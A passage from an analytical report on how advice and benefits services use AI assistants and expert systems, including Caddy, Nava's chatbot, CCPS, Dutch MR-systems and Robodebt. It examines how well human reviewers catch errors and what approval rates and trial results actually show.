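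Mistakes are also much rarer at work than in most of these experiments, where the AI was wrong 40 or 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 200 claims and an officer handles 20 claims a day. The officer will meet a mistake about once every two working weeks, after accepting nearly 200 correct recommendations. Somebody who spots most errors when half the answers are wrong may spot a much smaller share when errors are this rare. The officer may never find out about a missed mistake, because if a wrongly refused claimant does not challenge the decision, there may be no sign that it was wrong.

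Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not establish what happens to learning or people's existing skills. That matters for any design that relies on the officer's own judgement. Having the officer answer first is a useful check when they know the capital rule, but after two years of accepting the program's calculations, they may be guessing. Regular use could instead gradually teach officers the law, if they read the program's reasons.

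Laboratory tasks also remove choices that officers have. Janssen and colleagues allowed participants only to grant or refuse, and some were annoyed that they could not investigate further. In Joan's case, the officer should investigate further. Whether anyone rings the aunt will depend on the time available, what managers count and whether a colleague nearby has dealt with a similar claim. These experiments did not vary any of those factors.

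## Trials in working advice services

Since 2024 several advice services have tried language-model assistants during real work, where, unlike in laboratory experiments, a client is on the phone, others are waiting and a colleague may know the answer. The best known in Britain is Caddy, which Citizens Advice uses. Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities that give free help with benefits, debt, housing and other problems. In 1989 Tebbutt imagined a program that would prompt its advisers to ask a client the right questions.

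The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version in about four weeks. It then spent about a year developing a more robust version with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that makes AI tools for public services.

### How a question passes through Caddy

Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who picked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, there were too few experienced supervisors to keep up, and clients waited longer. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the routine that Caddy introduced. If Joan rang about the £1,800 from her aunt, it would go like this:

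1. Joan explains her problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's ordinary chat software.
3. Caddy searches two approved sources, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own reference material, and drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it or adds a note, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer and the note.
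6. The adviser explains it to Joan, adapting it to her situation.

Joan never uses the program herself, and the adviser and supervisor can both change its draft before she receives any advice. But both rely on the question the adviser typed at the second step. If it was "Client has £2,700 in savings, is she over the limit?", Caddy may answer correctly and the supervisor may rightly approve the answer, but Joan will still get bad advice because the adviser didn't mention the headstone. In the pilot, vague or incomplete questions produced worse drafts. The team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions, which would make it much more like the program Tebbutt described.

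The supervisor's work also changes, from finding the issues in the trainee's account to checking a finished answer. This is quicker, but people in the laboratory experiments often missed errors in answers written for them. Supervisors have some advantages over those people, including more knowledge of the law, links to the sources, and the explicit job of looking for mistakes.

### What the Caddy trial found

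The Caddy pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports the main results, as given by Andreas Varotsis of i.AI. Advisers used Caddy in more than 1,000 calls. Supervisors approved 80 per cent of its drafts without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

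*Caddy*, a summary on i.AI's website, describes this as a randomised controlled trial. *Insights*, i.AI's list of publications, includes full evaluations of other tools but only a March 2025 blog post on Caddy. The summaries omit the number of advisers, how i.AI assigned them to groups and the control group's actual scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference might be due to chance.

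If advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to report confidence, fewer than half of the reports from advisers without it can have been confident, since the higher share cannot exceed 100 per cent. That is low for a service that people rely on for their rent and benefits, and it suggests that advisers need help. But an adviser's confidence does not establish that an answer is accurate, as the experiment with the fictitious chatbot Theta showed.

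Later accounts state the findings more strongly. Advisers said they were able to resolve a problem more often, but i.AI's summary states that they did resolve more. A more recent i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, says that Caddy "doubled the confidence advisers had", but the finding was that twice as many advisers reported confidence, which does not show that each adviser's confidence doubled.

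The reported time savings also vary. Stanford Law School says response time fell from ten minutes to four. It calls this a 50 per cent drop, but it is 60 per cent. Baker (2025) reported for Sky News, in *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, that the average call had fallen from eight minutes to four. These are different measures, and Joan might want a faster answer without a shorter call. Some saving is easy to believe, because advisers had been putting callers on hold while they searched documents or consulted colleagues. That would be a better result than in the Los Angeles and Colorado trials, where assistants saved no significant time.

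It matters whether the ten minutes came from the control group or from earlier practice. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues also compared new questionnaires with those the office had previously sent on the same claims. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the old questionnaires in 54 per cent of comparisons and the old ones in 31 per cent. But they also preferred what officers wrote during the trial without the AI, by 56 per cent to 26. Those officers may have been unusually able, had more time, or taken more care because they were being watched. An office that compared the tool only with its own past work would have credited the software with the whole improvement.

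### What an 80 per cent approval rate can mean

Stanford Law School treats the approval rate as a measure of accuracy, stating that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". That is true only if supervisors caught every bad draft and approved every good one. The approval rate could be the same even if the advice were much worse, as these invented cases show. Each assumes that supervisors approve every good draft.

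| Drafts that are good | Bad drafts that supervisors pass | Drafts approved | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 80% | None |
| 70% | One in three | 80% | One in eight |
| 60% | Half | 80% | One in four |

The rate could also make Caddy look worse than it is. If 95 per cent of its drafts were good but supervisors reworded one in six of the good ones to suit the client, they would again pass about 80 per cent unchanged.

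An office could distinguish these cases by putting drafts it knew to be wrong into the supervisors' queue and counting how many they approved. Suppose supervisors approved 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20 per cent. If they missed real errors at the same rate and approved every good draft, an overall approval rate of 80 per cent would mean that 75 per cent of Caddy's drafts were good and another 5 per cent were wrong but approved (20 per cent of the remaining 25). One approved answer in sixteen would then be wrong.

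The software would have to stop planted errors from reaching the adviser. Supervisors ought to know that such tests happen, but not when. Drafts that supervisors have already rejected contain realistic errors, but they would make the test too easy because someone has already caught each one. A specialist would need to write some harder ones, including answers that state the general rule correctly but are wrong for the client. A gentler method is to have a specialist answer a sample of the same questions without seeing the drafts, then compare the answers with the drafts.

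i.AI has used something like that second method for Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. In a Scottish consultation, experts reviewed more than 2,000 responses by hand as a benchmark. For a later consultation on disability benefits and employment support, i.AI reported that 125 reviewers kept the tool's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses and took only 19 seconds over each. Nineteen seconds may be plenty for a two-line comment, or it may be too short to think of a theme the tool had missed. The figure for unchanged themes cannot settle which.

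### Answers without a supervisor

The supervisor's check was one of four principles that Citizens Advice set at the start. It meant that every answer still had to go through a supervisor, and supervisors were in short supply. Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began exploring this for experienced staff.

Letting selected advisers approve drafts without a supervisor is reasonable for routine questions, but they would regularly meet drafts that need correcting. If supervisors alter or reject one draft in five, as in the pilot, an adviser who asks five questions a day will meet one such draft a day on average. Some will need only changes in wording. In the rest, the adviser will have to notice what a supervisor would have noticed, which the Los Angeles caseworkers seldom did. Experience was a poor guide to who would notice errors there,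 so a test with known errors would be a better way to choose these advisers than length of service.

Whether a question is "low-risk" is also hard to judge in advance. The answer to a question about the savings limit would determine whether Joan had any income, yet that question looks like one of the safest an adviser could ask.

Stuart Pearson, who leads innovation at the local group that built Caddy, defended the supervisor's role in *Building Caddy*, an account from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. Asked whether the check was unnecessary and the money better spent on training, Pearson called it a crucial safeguard, but added that the team planned to automate consistently correct answers. Pearson also used the check to explain how Caddy fits the accreditation rules for immigration advice, saying that the program does not give advice directly because an accredited supervisor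 validates what it writes. That reasoning would still hold if accredited advisers approved the answers themselves, but not if nobody checked them.

Stanford Law School describes the planned automation as a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review and that might eventually support a chatbot for clients. Every answer would need a date, and somebody would have to withdraw answers that a change in the law had made out of date. Even then, an accurate answer can be unsuitable for a particular client. A chatbot might correctly tell a client that savings over the limit end their entitlement, but if the client was using it alone, no adviser would be there to check whose savings they were.

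By 2026 more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it, according to *Building better frontline services*. i.AI hopes to reach all 250. The page reports a 90 per cent approval rating among advisers, which measures whether they like the tool, not whether supervisors passed its drafts. It also says that Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", whereas in 2025 a supervisor had to review every one. This may just be loose wording, but if practice has changed, whoever decides when a check is needed now holds much of the responsibility that supervisors used to have.

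*Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, describes a three-month experiment that dxw helped to run at the Department for Education. The project gave an AI assistant to a central team of experts who write guidance and answer regional officers' questions about it. Team members first commented on the assistant's answers to old queries. They then used an improved version on new queries for a fortnight and kept diaries.

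The assistant could not answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it was very helpful in finding the relevant parts of national guidance for an expert who already knew those circumstances. It saved no time on questions that people could answer from memory, and it seemed to do worse when its documents covered many parts of a complicated subject. That last finding should concern Citizens Advice, where one call may involve benefits, rent arrears and a dispute with an energy company. dxw gives no figures for accuracy or time, but its conclusion that users "will need to recognise inaccurate answers" fits the evidence from Los Angeles. It also suggests that an assistant is safest for users who know enough to spot its mistakes, although they need it least.

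### Caseworkers who could take it or leave it

Nava's chatbot gave its answers directly to caseworkers, without a supervisor checking them first, so its pilot gives some idea of how people behave when they approve answers for themselves. Amplifi, a nonprofit, put the chatbot inside Benefit Navigator, its web tool for helping clients find benefits and tax credits. Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks, with a non-randomised comparison group.

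Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes how the program was designed to limit wrong answers. The program draws only on the official documents that caseworkers train on, and it has instructions to say it does not know when those contain no answer. Below each summary, it prints the relevant passages word for word. For these quotations, the language model supplies only the document and paragraph numbers it used, and ordinary software copies the text, so the model has little chance to invent a source.

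The model selects the paragraphs to quote, so a genuine quotation can appear below a wrong answer if the model has missed an exception. The pilot did not compare versions with and without quotations, so it cannot show how many mistakes the quotations helped people catch.

About 65 per cent of the caseworkers who had the chatbot used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. A few "super users" sent a disproportionate share, so a typical user probably sent fewer. Use declined over time. It was higher at offices that see many clients briefly than at those that support the same people for months. The keenest users worked where managers kept encouraging staff to use the tool and colleagues helped one another with it.

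Some caseworkers had sensible reasons for not using the chatbot. In Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), they said they feared passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot also had no information about nearby shelters or hotlines, which a client in crisis may need more than an explanation of tax credits. Other caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool was there. A manager who saw only that usage was falling could not tell whether caseworkers were being cautious or had forgotten the tool, and might press them all to use it more. That would remove a protection, because these caseworkers could ignore the chatbot without having to justify themselves.

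Opinions were mixed. Chen and colleagues report a Net Promoter Score of 11, which is the percentage of people who rate a product 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who rate it 6 or below. Since 40 per cent gave a 9 or 10, about 29 per cent must have given a 6 or below. Nava elsewhere gives the median rating, 8, and describes it as high satisfaction. The two figures are compatible, but the median does not show how many users gave low ratings.

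The pilot also tested whether the chatbot made the rules easier to learn and reduced stress. The results suggested that it did but were inconclusive, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the full report, nevertheless says that the chatbot made the rules easier to learn. The 40 per cent gain in accuracy usually cited in accounts of the pilot comes from the separate randomised trial, which had no real clients. Nobody has published a comparable figure for answers given to real clients.

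### Letters that advisers check against their own advice

Advisers can check a draft most reliably when they already know what it should contain. The Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs National Debtline, tested a tool that produces drafts of this kind. After each call, National Debtline sends the client a letter confirming the advice. The existing letters come from standard templates, and clients can find them long and generic. The new tool writes a personal letter from the call transcript and the client's record.

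Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) reports the results of two pilots, each with 20 advisers. The advisers judged 191 letters in the first pilot and, after the developers had refined the model, 370 in the second.

| Advisers' judgement of the letter | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the advice correctly | 27.2% | 18.9% |
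| Left out something it should have included | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Included something it should not have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Had none of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The charity reported that over 45 per cent of letters were ready to go to clients unchanged, and a further 47 per cent needed no more than two or three minutes' editing. Advisers rated 7.3 per cent unsuitable even after a quick edit.

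The ratings give a better impression than the first row of the table. If they are for the second pilot, as they appear to be, advisers found wrong advice in about 70 letters but rated only 27 unsuitable. So at least 43 letters misreported the advice but were still rated as sendable or nearly so. The ratings measure how much work a letter needs, and a wrong figure may well take ten seconds to correct, so they are not unreasonable. But an error that is quick to fix can do serious harm if nobody fixes it. For example, a client who reads that they should pay a credit card before the rent may lose their home.

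Joseph (2026), the charity's director of strategy, concludes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that staff must always review what the tool writes. Although 45 per cent of the letters are ready to send, nobody knows which ones until an adviser has read them, so the service cannot send those automatically and check only the rest. The tool also does not save advisers time here, because it replaces templates that were already automatic. In return for the extra work, the charity gets a letter about the client's own situation, which it would not otherwise have the resources to produce.

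The adviser's check is stronger than a Caddy supervisor's in one respect, because the adviser took part in the conversation and reached a conclusion before the program wrote anything. But the check cannot catch bad advice the adviser gave in that conversation. If the adviser wrongly told Joan on the phone that the £1,800 was hers, an accurate letter would repeat the mistake and the adviser would approve it.

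### From answering questions to filling in forms

Nava and Amplifi have since built an assistant that fills in benefit applications. About a dozen staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California were piloting it in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*. While the caseworker talks to the client, the assistant searches the organisation's databases and benefit systems and enters what it finds. The caseworker corrects and approves the form.

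This is a larger step than it may look, because a caseworker has to explain a chatbot's answer, write it down or otherwise act on it, and may notice a problem while doing so. With the form-filling assistant, the caseworker has to intervene to stop a wrong entry. An entry of "£2,700" in the savings box would go to the department as Joan's own statement, and the official reading it would have no reason to suspect that a program had copied it from a bank record.

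The designers have included some safeguards. The program flags each field it has filled and explains why it chose that information. It also scans the form first and lists what is missing, so the caseworker can ask for a medical record while the client is still there. The list seems better than the flags for preserving judgement, because the caseworker has to ask the client about what is missing. The program flags every field it fills, so if it fills 50 of the 60 boxes on a form, the flag on the savings box will look like the 49 others.

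Staff also said that watching the program work distracted them from the client, so it now hides its processing details unless someone opens them. They were probably right, since an adviser who is looking at Joan is more likely to hear about the headstone than one who is watching a progress display. But the adviser then has to check the whole form at the end, perhaps with the next client waiting. New Medicaid work requirements are also likely to increase caseloads in American offices. The early reports from Riverside are favourable, but they are staff impressions and contain no count of wrong entries, caught or missed.

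### Whether clients got what they were owed

None of these services has reported whether its clients ended up with the right benefit or a better way out of debt. The Money Advice Trust intends to find out by sending different letters to different clients and comparing what happens. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists i.AI's standard measures as time saved, quality of output, user satisfaction, running costs, usage and potential reach. A tool could do well on all of these while leaving clients no better off, for example if advisers quickly answered clients' questions but missed benefits the clients had never heard of.

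Outcomes can also be measured, though this is harder. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice directly to the public and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial will count how often councils come to owe a legal duty to people who are homeless or at risk of homelessness. The result will need careful interpretation, since the number could also fall if the chatbot put people off approaching the council.

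More than 70 offices are waiting for Caddy, which is a good opportunity for a similar test. i.AI notes that people in its control groups have sometimes borrowed a colleague's laptop to use the tool being tested. To avoid this, it suggests staggering access or assigning whole teams. i.AI could draw lots for the order in which the offices receive Caddy, then compare clients at the early offices with clients at the late ones.

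Researchers could ring a sample of clients three months after their call and ask whether they had claimed, what the department decided and whether they had challenged it. Suppose 60 per cent of clients with a benefits problem normally get what they are entitled to, and Caddy raises this to 65. A trial would need about 1,500 clients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice because clients of the same office tend to get similar results. That is many more than the first trial's 1,000 or so calls, but a small fraction of the 2.8 million people the network helped in 2024. A specialist would also have to review some of the cases, because a client like Joan who was wrongly told she had too much capital would probably believe, and report, that she had not been entitled to anything.

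## The record of expert systems in benefits offices

For more than thirty years, government departments have used expert systems to decide claims, and auditors and academics have examined some of the results. The deciding officers who use these systems can refuse a claim, unlike the advisers in the Caddy pilot.

One of the fullest accounts is of the Compensation Claims Processing System (CCPS), which Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs introduced in 1994. The department pays a pension if military service caused a veteran's illness, injury or death, and the system helps officers decide whether it did. SoftLaw, the firm where Dayal and Johnson worked, built the system. The paper *CCPS*, by Burgess, Cremen and colleagues, describes it from the builders' point of view.

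### Pancreatitis, gallstones and the liver

Before CCPS, a claim passed through at least nine stages. Each officer dealt with one aspect, and nobody was responsible for the whole. The six regional offices accepted between 55 and 68 per cent of disability claims, and differences between their populations did not explain the gap. Claimants appealed against more than 30 per cent of decisions, and about 40 per cent of those appeals changed the decision. Yet many claims involved the same medical conditions, with 17 conditions accounting for 60 per cent of claims in a survey of 500.

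The department began by writing a Statement of Principles for each of 130 common conditions, listing the circumstances in which it would accept that service was the cause. For some veterans, hepatitis B would generally qualify if they had been held as prisoners of war by the Japanese, or had received a poorly screened blood transfusion for another condition caused by service.

Many conditions counted as service-related if another service-related condition had caused them. Pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, counted if service-related gallstones had caused it, and gallstones counted if service-related cirrhosis of the liver had caused them. An officer who wanted to reject a claim for pancreatitis might therefore have to investigate the veteran's gallstones and liver first. For some conditions, checking every route could in theory mean investigating more than seven others.

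The law required the department to look for every possible ground for accepting a claim, including grounds the veteran had not mentioned. CCPS enforced this duty by preventing officers from rejecting a claim until they had ruled out every route to acceptance. Officers could choose which route to try first, and could accept the claim as soon as the facts supported one. The program listed the linked conditions, the officer crossed off any the veteran was known never to have had, and the program put questions about the rest into a questionnaire for the veteran's doctor.

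This limited the officer's autonomy, but in the claimant's favour. If Joan's capital rule had worked the same way, the program could not have refused her over the £2,700 until the officer had found out whether any of it belonged to someone else. Acceptances get less scrutiny than refusals, however, so the department will probably pay some people who do not qualify. Accepting that risk may be right for veterans, whose records are often decades old, but a department under pressure to reduce overpayments might choose differently.

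Officers apparently struggled to apply the Statements without the software. When the department first issued them on paper, the offices' acceptance rates moved further apart. Burgess and colleagues report this without figures, and it helps their case for the program. But it is plausible, because an officer who overlooks the link between gallstones and cirrhosis will reject a claim that a more thorough colleague would accept.

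### One officer where there had been nine

With CCPS, one officer could take a claim from registration to payment. In more than 90 per cent of claims, officers no longer needed to consult the department's doctors, and the department cut its target time from 180 days to 28. In Queensland, officers began telephoning veterans and completing the questions during the call, whereas previously they would not have known which questions to ask.

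For these officers, the system came close to Tebbutt's standard. Each was now responsible for a whole claim, which nobody had been before, and spoke to the claimant. They still had to decide what to believe, because service records could be incomplete or inaccurate and often the only evidence was the veteran's own statement.

The same system replaced other staff. The project's aims included employing fewer people, using doctors less and having lower-graded staff make the decisions. The department had to negotiate with staff associations over redeploying displaced workers. Much of the doctors' judgement had moved into the Statements, where experts exercised it once for all future claims. This seems reasonable for routine claims, since almost 90 per cent of those surveyed cited smoking that had begun in the forces. But a doctor reading an unusual file might notice something that no Statement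 covered, and after CCPS was introduced most files no longer went to a doctor.

A department can truthfully say that a system assists its officers even if the system has removed several other people from the decision. Whether removing them is acceptable depends on what they contributed. A clerk who only passed the file on contributed little, but a doctor may have been the only person able to see that a general medical rule did not fit the case.

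### What later audits found

The builders wrote before CCPS was in full use, so some of the benefits they reported were forecasts. The Australian National Audit Office's *Review of Veterans' Appeals Against Disability Compensation Entitlement Decisions* (2001) gives an independent view and summarises a 1996–97 audit.

| | Builders' account, 1994 | Later audits |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | Target cut from 180 days to 28 | Average fell from 157 days in 1991–92 to 102 in 1995–96, and later to about 73 |
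| Savings | More than A$3 million a year expected | About A$3 million a year, as a tentative estimate |
| Development | A success that took persistence | About a year late, at over A$7 million, roughly double earlier estimates |
| Consistency | The same policy applied in every case | Substantial improvement, with some acceptance rates converging |
| Appeals | Dramatic reduction expected | Appeals to the review board fell by almost 20 per cent as a share of claims decided |

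CCPS was an improvement, though smaller than its builders' figures suggest. The builders compared two targets, while the actual average time fell by a little over half. By the 2001 audit, the department's target was 75 days, and nobody seems to have expected 28 days. The department estimated that about 30 per cent fewer staff were completing almost 30 per cent more decisions.

Some of the improvement came from other changes made in the same period. The government made the Statements legally binding on officers and appeal bodies, and had an independent medical panel write them. The department also began reviewing many more of its own decisions before appeals reached the review board, which helps explain the fall in appeals. Binding rules would probably have made decisions more consistent even without a computer, although the paper trial suggests they would have worked less well.

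The auditors also found that officers often did not record which evidence had led them to refuse a claim, which weakened accountability. When a veteran appealed, a colleague had to go through the file, sometimes several volumes long, and "second guess" what the officer had relied on. Some managers said marking the relevant documents would take too long. The auditors disagreed, because officers were already deciding claims faster than their target required.

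The program also supplied the templates for letters explaining decisions to veterans. The Australian National Audit Office's *Veterans’ Appeals Against Disability Compensation Decisions Follow-up Audit* (2003) reports that the department rewrote these in October 2001 to make them clearer. It also found that officers were documenting their evidence better. A program that guides an officer through every question does not necessarily leave a record that someone else can challenge unless its designers require one.

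One appeal in the 2001 audit shows how much judgement the Statements left to people. A widow argued that the strain of serving on merchant ships in the Second World War had led her husband to drink heavily, and that he had died of cirrhosis as a result. The Statement on cirrhosis included drinking at least 150 kilograms of alcohol within ten years, which he may well have done. The review board accepted that his service had made him a heavy drinker, but most of it had been on British ships, which did not count under Australian law. Only two periods of about two and a half months each, on coastal ships, qualified. The board could not link his drinking to those periods, so it refused the claim. A program could have compared his drinking with the threshold, but a person still had to judge whether the qualifying service had caused it.

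The department has since had serious delays. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office found that it handled most claims within its targets, but that a minority took far too long because of inefficient handling. The queue of compensation claims reached 45,000 in late 2022, and the department hired more than 500 extra staff to help clear it, according to AAP. The audit office's *Portfolio overview* for 2026–27 still lists the department's ability to maintain the quality of its decisions among its main risks. The law and the number of claims both changed, so these problems don't prove that CCPS stopped working, but they do suggest that one successful system will not keep a department efficient permanently.

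### Dutch councils and the drafts officials left alone

In the Netherlands, municipalities run general assistance, the payment for people with no other adequate income. In the 1980s, researchers developed an expert system for it called Tessec, and several studies found that it could improve decisions. But the municipalities did not adopt it, and its development stopped. By the early 2000s, they were widely using a newer family of programs, the MR-systems, that did the same job in much the same way.

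Because the programs were so similar, Svensson (2002) attributes the difference to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation. In a second account, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, Svensson (2002) points to national rules, the professional status of the officials and closer scrutiny of their offices. Good test results had not been enough to sell Tessec, but a municipality that expects inspectors to check its decisions against the rules has an obvious reason to buy a program that applies them. That reason has little to do with whether the program helps officials to think.

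According to *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, by about 2000 most researchers had replaced the term "expert system" with "decision support" because the older term seemed too ambitious. The early systems had been expensive to maintain, and their developers had paid too little attention to what users needed. An office cannot assume from the name alone that a product sold as decision support leaves its officials free to decide.

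In *Expert system support and juridical quality*, Groothuis and Svensson (2000) asked whether expert systems made decisions legally sound. Groothuis (2006) reports the full results in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*. Groothuis drew a random sample of 30 from the 1,145 first decisions on general assistance that one municipality made in 1999. Officials had answered questions in an MR-system that drafted a report and a decision, which they could edit. Groothuis checked each file against the assistance law and the general rules for government decisions, and found 25 errors.

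| Help the program gave with the task | Errors in content | Errors in stated reasons | Errors in procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The single error on a fully supported task probably happened because an official gave the program a wrong answer. On partly supported tasks, the 11 errors in the stated reasons came from the program's draft, which left out some grounds or steps in the calculation. Officials could have corrected the text by hand but did not.

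The five content errors under incomplete support were more serious. All concerned penalties imposed on people who were claiming or receiving assistance, where the law required officials to consider certain circumstances first. The Dutch program drafted the penalty without helping officials consider those circumstances, which made that step easy to skip, and they skipped it. CCPS, by contrast, would not let an officer reject a veteran's claim until the relevant questions had been answered.

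These results fit the laboratory evidence that people often accept a confident draft, but the sample is small and comes from one municipality. Nobody checked comparable decisions made without the program, so the officials might have made more errors on their own. The table counts errors but does not show how often each kind of task came up. The results therefore cannot prove that incomplete help is worse than none, though 16 errors are a good reason to look for tasks that a program appears to have finished but has not.

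The results were different for a larger housing assistance system, which processed 75 per cent of applications with no human involvement and sent letters that nobody had checked. Groothuis examined 200 of about 1,031,000 decisions made in one year. None had an error in content, probably because the housing rules left no room for judgement. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 1.5 per cent, or some 15,000 decisions. Sixteen letters gave inadequate reasons because the standard text left out steps. If the sample was typical, roughly 80,000 households received such a letter that year.

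The results support automating calculations under fixed rules, provided that somebody checks the standard letters. They do not show that the municipality should have removed its officials too. The housing program had an easier task, since it never had to decide whether someone's circumstances justified a lighter penalty.

In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) looked for wrong decisions that arise even when a program's rules and reasoning are sound. From earlier research they identified five possible causes in the way user and program work together, and they used these to examine risks in a Dutch municipality. Groothuis's files contain clear examples. An official who types a wrong answer, or forgets circumstances the program does not ask about, can produce an unlawful decision even when the rules are correct. Testing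 the program alone will miss these errors, so an office needs to check finished decisions against the original files.

### Less-trained caseworkers with a program

Expert systems may help officials who lack specialist knowledge more than they help specialists. *An Intelligent System for Case Review and Risk Assessment in Social Services* (Nolan, 1998) reports that after four years with DISXPERT, which supported referrals to back-to-work services, paraprofessional caseworkers made assessments faster and more accurately than fully qualified specialists working by hand.

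This is encouraging for agencies that cannot hire enough specialists, but Nolan also built the system, and the study compared paraprofessionals using DISXPERT with more highly trained specialists working without it. It therefore does not show how well the specialists would have done with the program. Nor does it show whether the paraprofessionals were using their own judgement or simply entering facts.

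A referral is also easier to correct than a refusal. Somebody sent to an unsuitable service can say so at the first meeting, whereas somebody who loses a benefit may have no income while they challenge the decision. DISXPERT may have given caseworkers more autonomy, since it let them make assessments that might otherwise have needed a specialist. It could also reduce an agency's need for specialists, as with the Australian doctors.

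### Changing the law to suit the computer

A government can also reduce the need for judgement before anyone writes a program. In April 1988, Britain replaced Supplementary Benefit, the payment in Joan's example, with Income Support. Supplementary Benefit had taken more account of individual needs and left officials limited discretion. Income Support used broader categories, and officials assessed claims more mechanically. Morgan, in *Social welfare benefits and technology*, recalls that the system was redesigned partly to make it easier to computerise.

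Morgan's firm has made benefit calculators for advisers since the early 1980s, so he was well placed to see the change. But he was writing thirty years later, and he describes computerisation as only one of the reasons for it. Some discretion also remained after 1988, because the new Social Fund let officials decide on some one-off grants and loans within a fixed budget.

The change still matters for how we judge advisory systems. If the law once allowed an officer to pay more because of a claimant's particular needs, a program could show the officer those needs and leave the decision open. Once the law fixes the amount, the officer has no decision for the program to advise on. A survey might then find that officers agreed with the computer in every case, but only because Parliament had removed the other options.

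Fixed rules did not necessarily leave claimants worse off, since they are easier to predict and prevent officers from favouring people they like. Morgan says that the new schemes had much to criticise but worked administratively, and that the overnight change went smoothly. He is much harsher about Universal Credit, the later attempt to combine several benefits. The government planned to have all 6 million people affected on it by 2017, but only about 260,000 were receiving it by then. His firm took about three weeks to write a calculator for the new benefit once the regulations were published. Collecting correct facts and paying millions of people on time proved much harder than the calculation.

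### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped using people to check evidence. The country's welfare agency had long compared the fortnightly income that claimants reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, an officer could ask the claimant or an employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt, but staff could investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year.

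From 2015 the agency began to automate this work, and soon planned for several hundred thousand cases a year. It wrote to people telling them to explain the mismatch themselves, often for jobs they had held years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system commonly spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

An invented example shows why this went wrong. A man is unemployed for the first half of the year and claims benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$1,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. His annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that he was overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight he claimed and bills him for A$2,600, although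 he owes nothing.

The arithmetic was correct, so testing the calculation would not have found the fault. The program wrongly treated an average as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, when a single payslip could have disproved the figure. In effect, the program's result became the decision unless the claimant stopped it, and claimants had less time, information and legal knowledge than an officer. A 2021 Federal Court judgment put the debts the government had unlawfully claimed at no less than A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people.

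Robodebt was far cruder than CCPS, and it would be unfair to treat it as typical of expert systems. Both programs made one person responsible for gathering the evidence. CCPS gave an officer the right questions and did not allow a refusal until they were answered, whereas Robodebt could assume the answer if a claimant did not reply.

### Officials who almost never disagree

Officials can have the power to change a system's recommendations and rarely use it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about them. The group determined what kind of help a person could get. Counsellors could change a person's group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported in 2015 that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

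That is about one change in every 170 cases. A program that was nearly always right would need few changes. But if this one put one person in ten in the wrong group, counsellors would have left at least 94 per cent of the mistakes in place, even if every change corrected one. An error rate that high would not be surprising, because people's prospects of work are hard to predict.

By contrast, the doctors in the studies that Richard and colleagues cite overrode most recommendations. A doctor can dismiss an irrelevant alert with a click, while a counsellor who changes a group may have to justify it to a manager. Override rates therefore depend as much on how hard it is to disagree as on how good the advice is. An office that publishes its override rate should also check a sample of cases to find out how often the program was wrong.

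Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, write that evidence on how predictive tools affect real practice "remains limited". They studied child protection staff in a large American county, where a technical constraint in the software limited access to a risk score in a way that resembled an experiment. A benefits office could create such a comparison deliberately by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of claims. If officers decided those claims much as they decided the others, the program would be having little effect. Otherwise, reviewers could find out which decisions were better.

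### Choosing which cases a person will check

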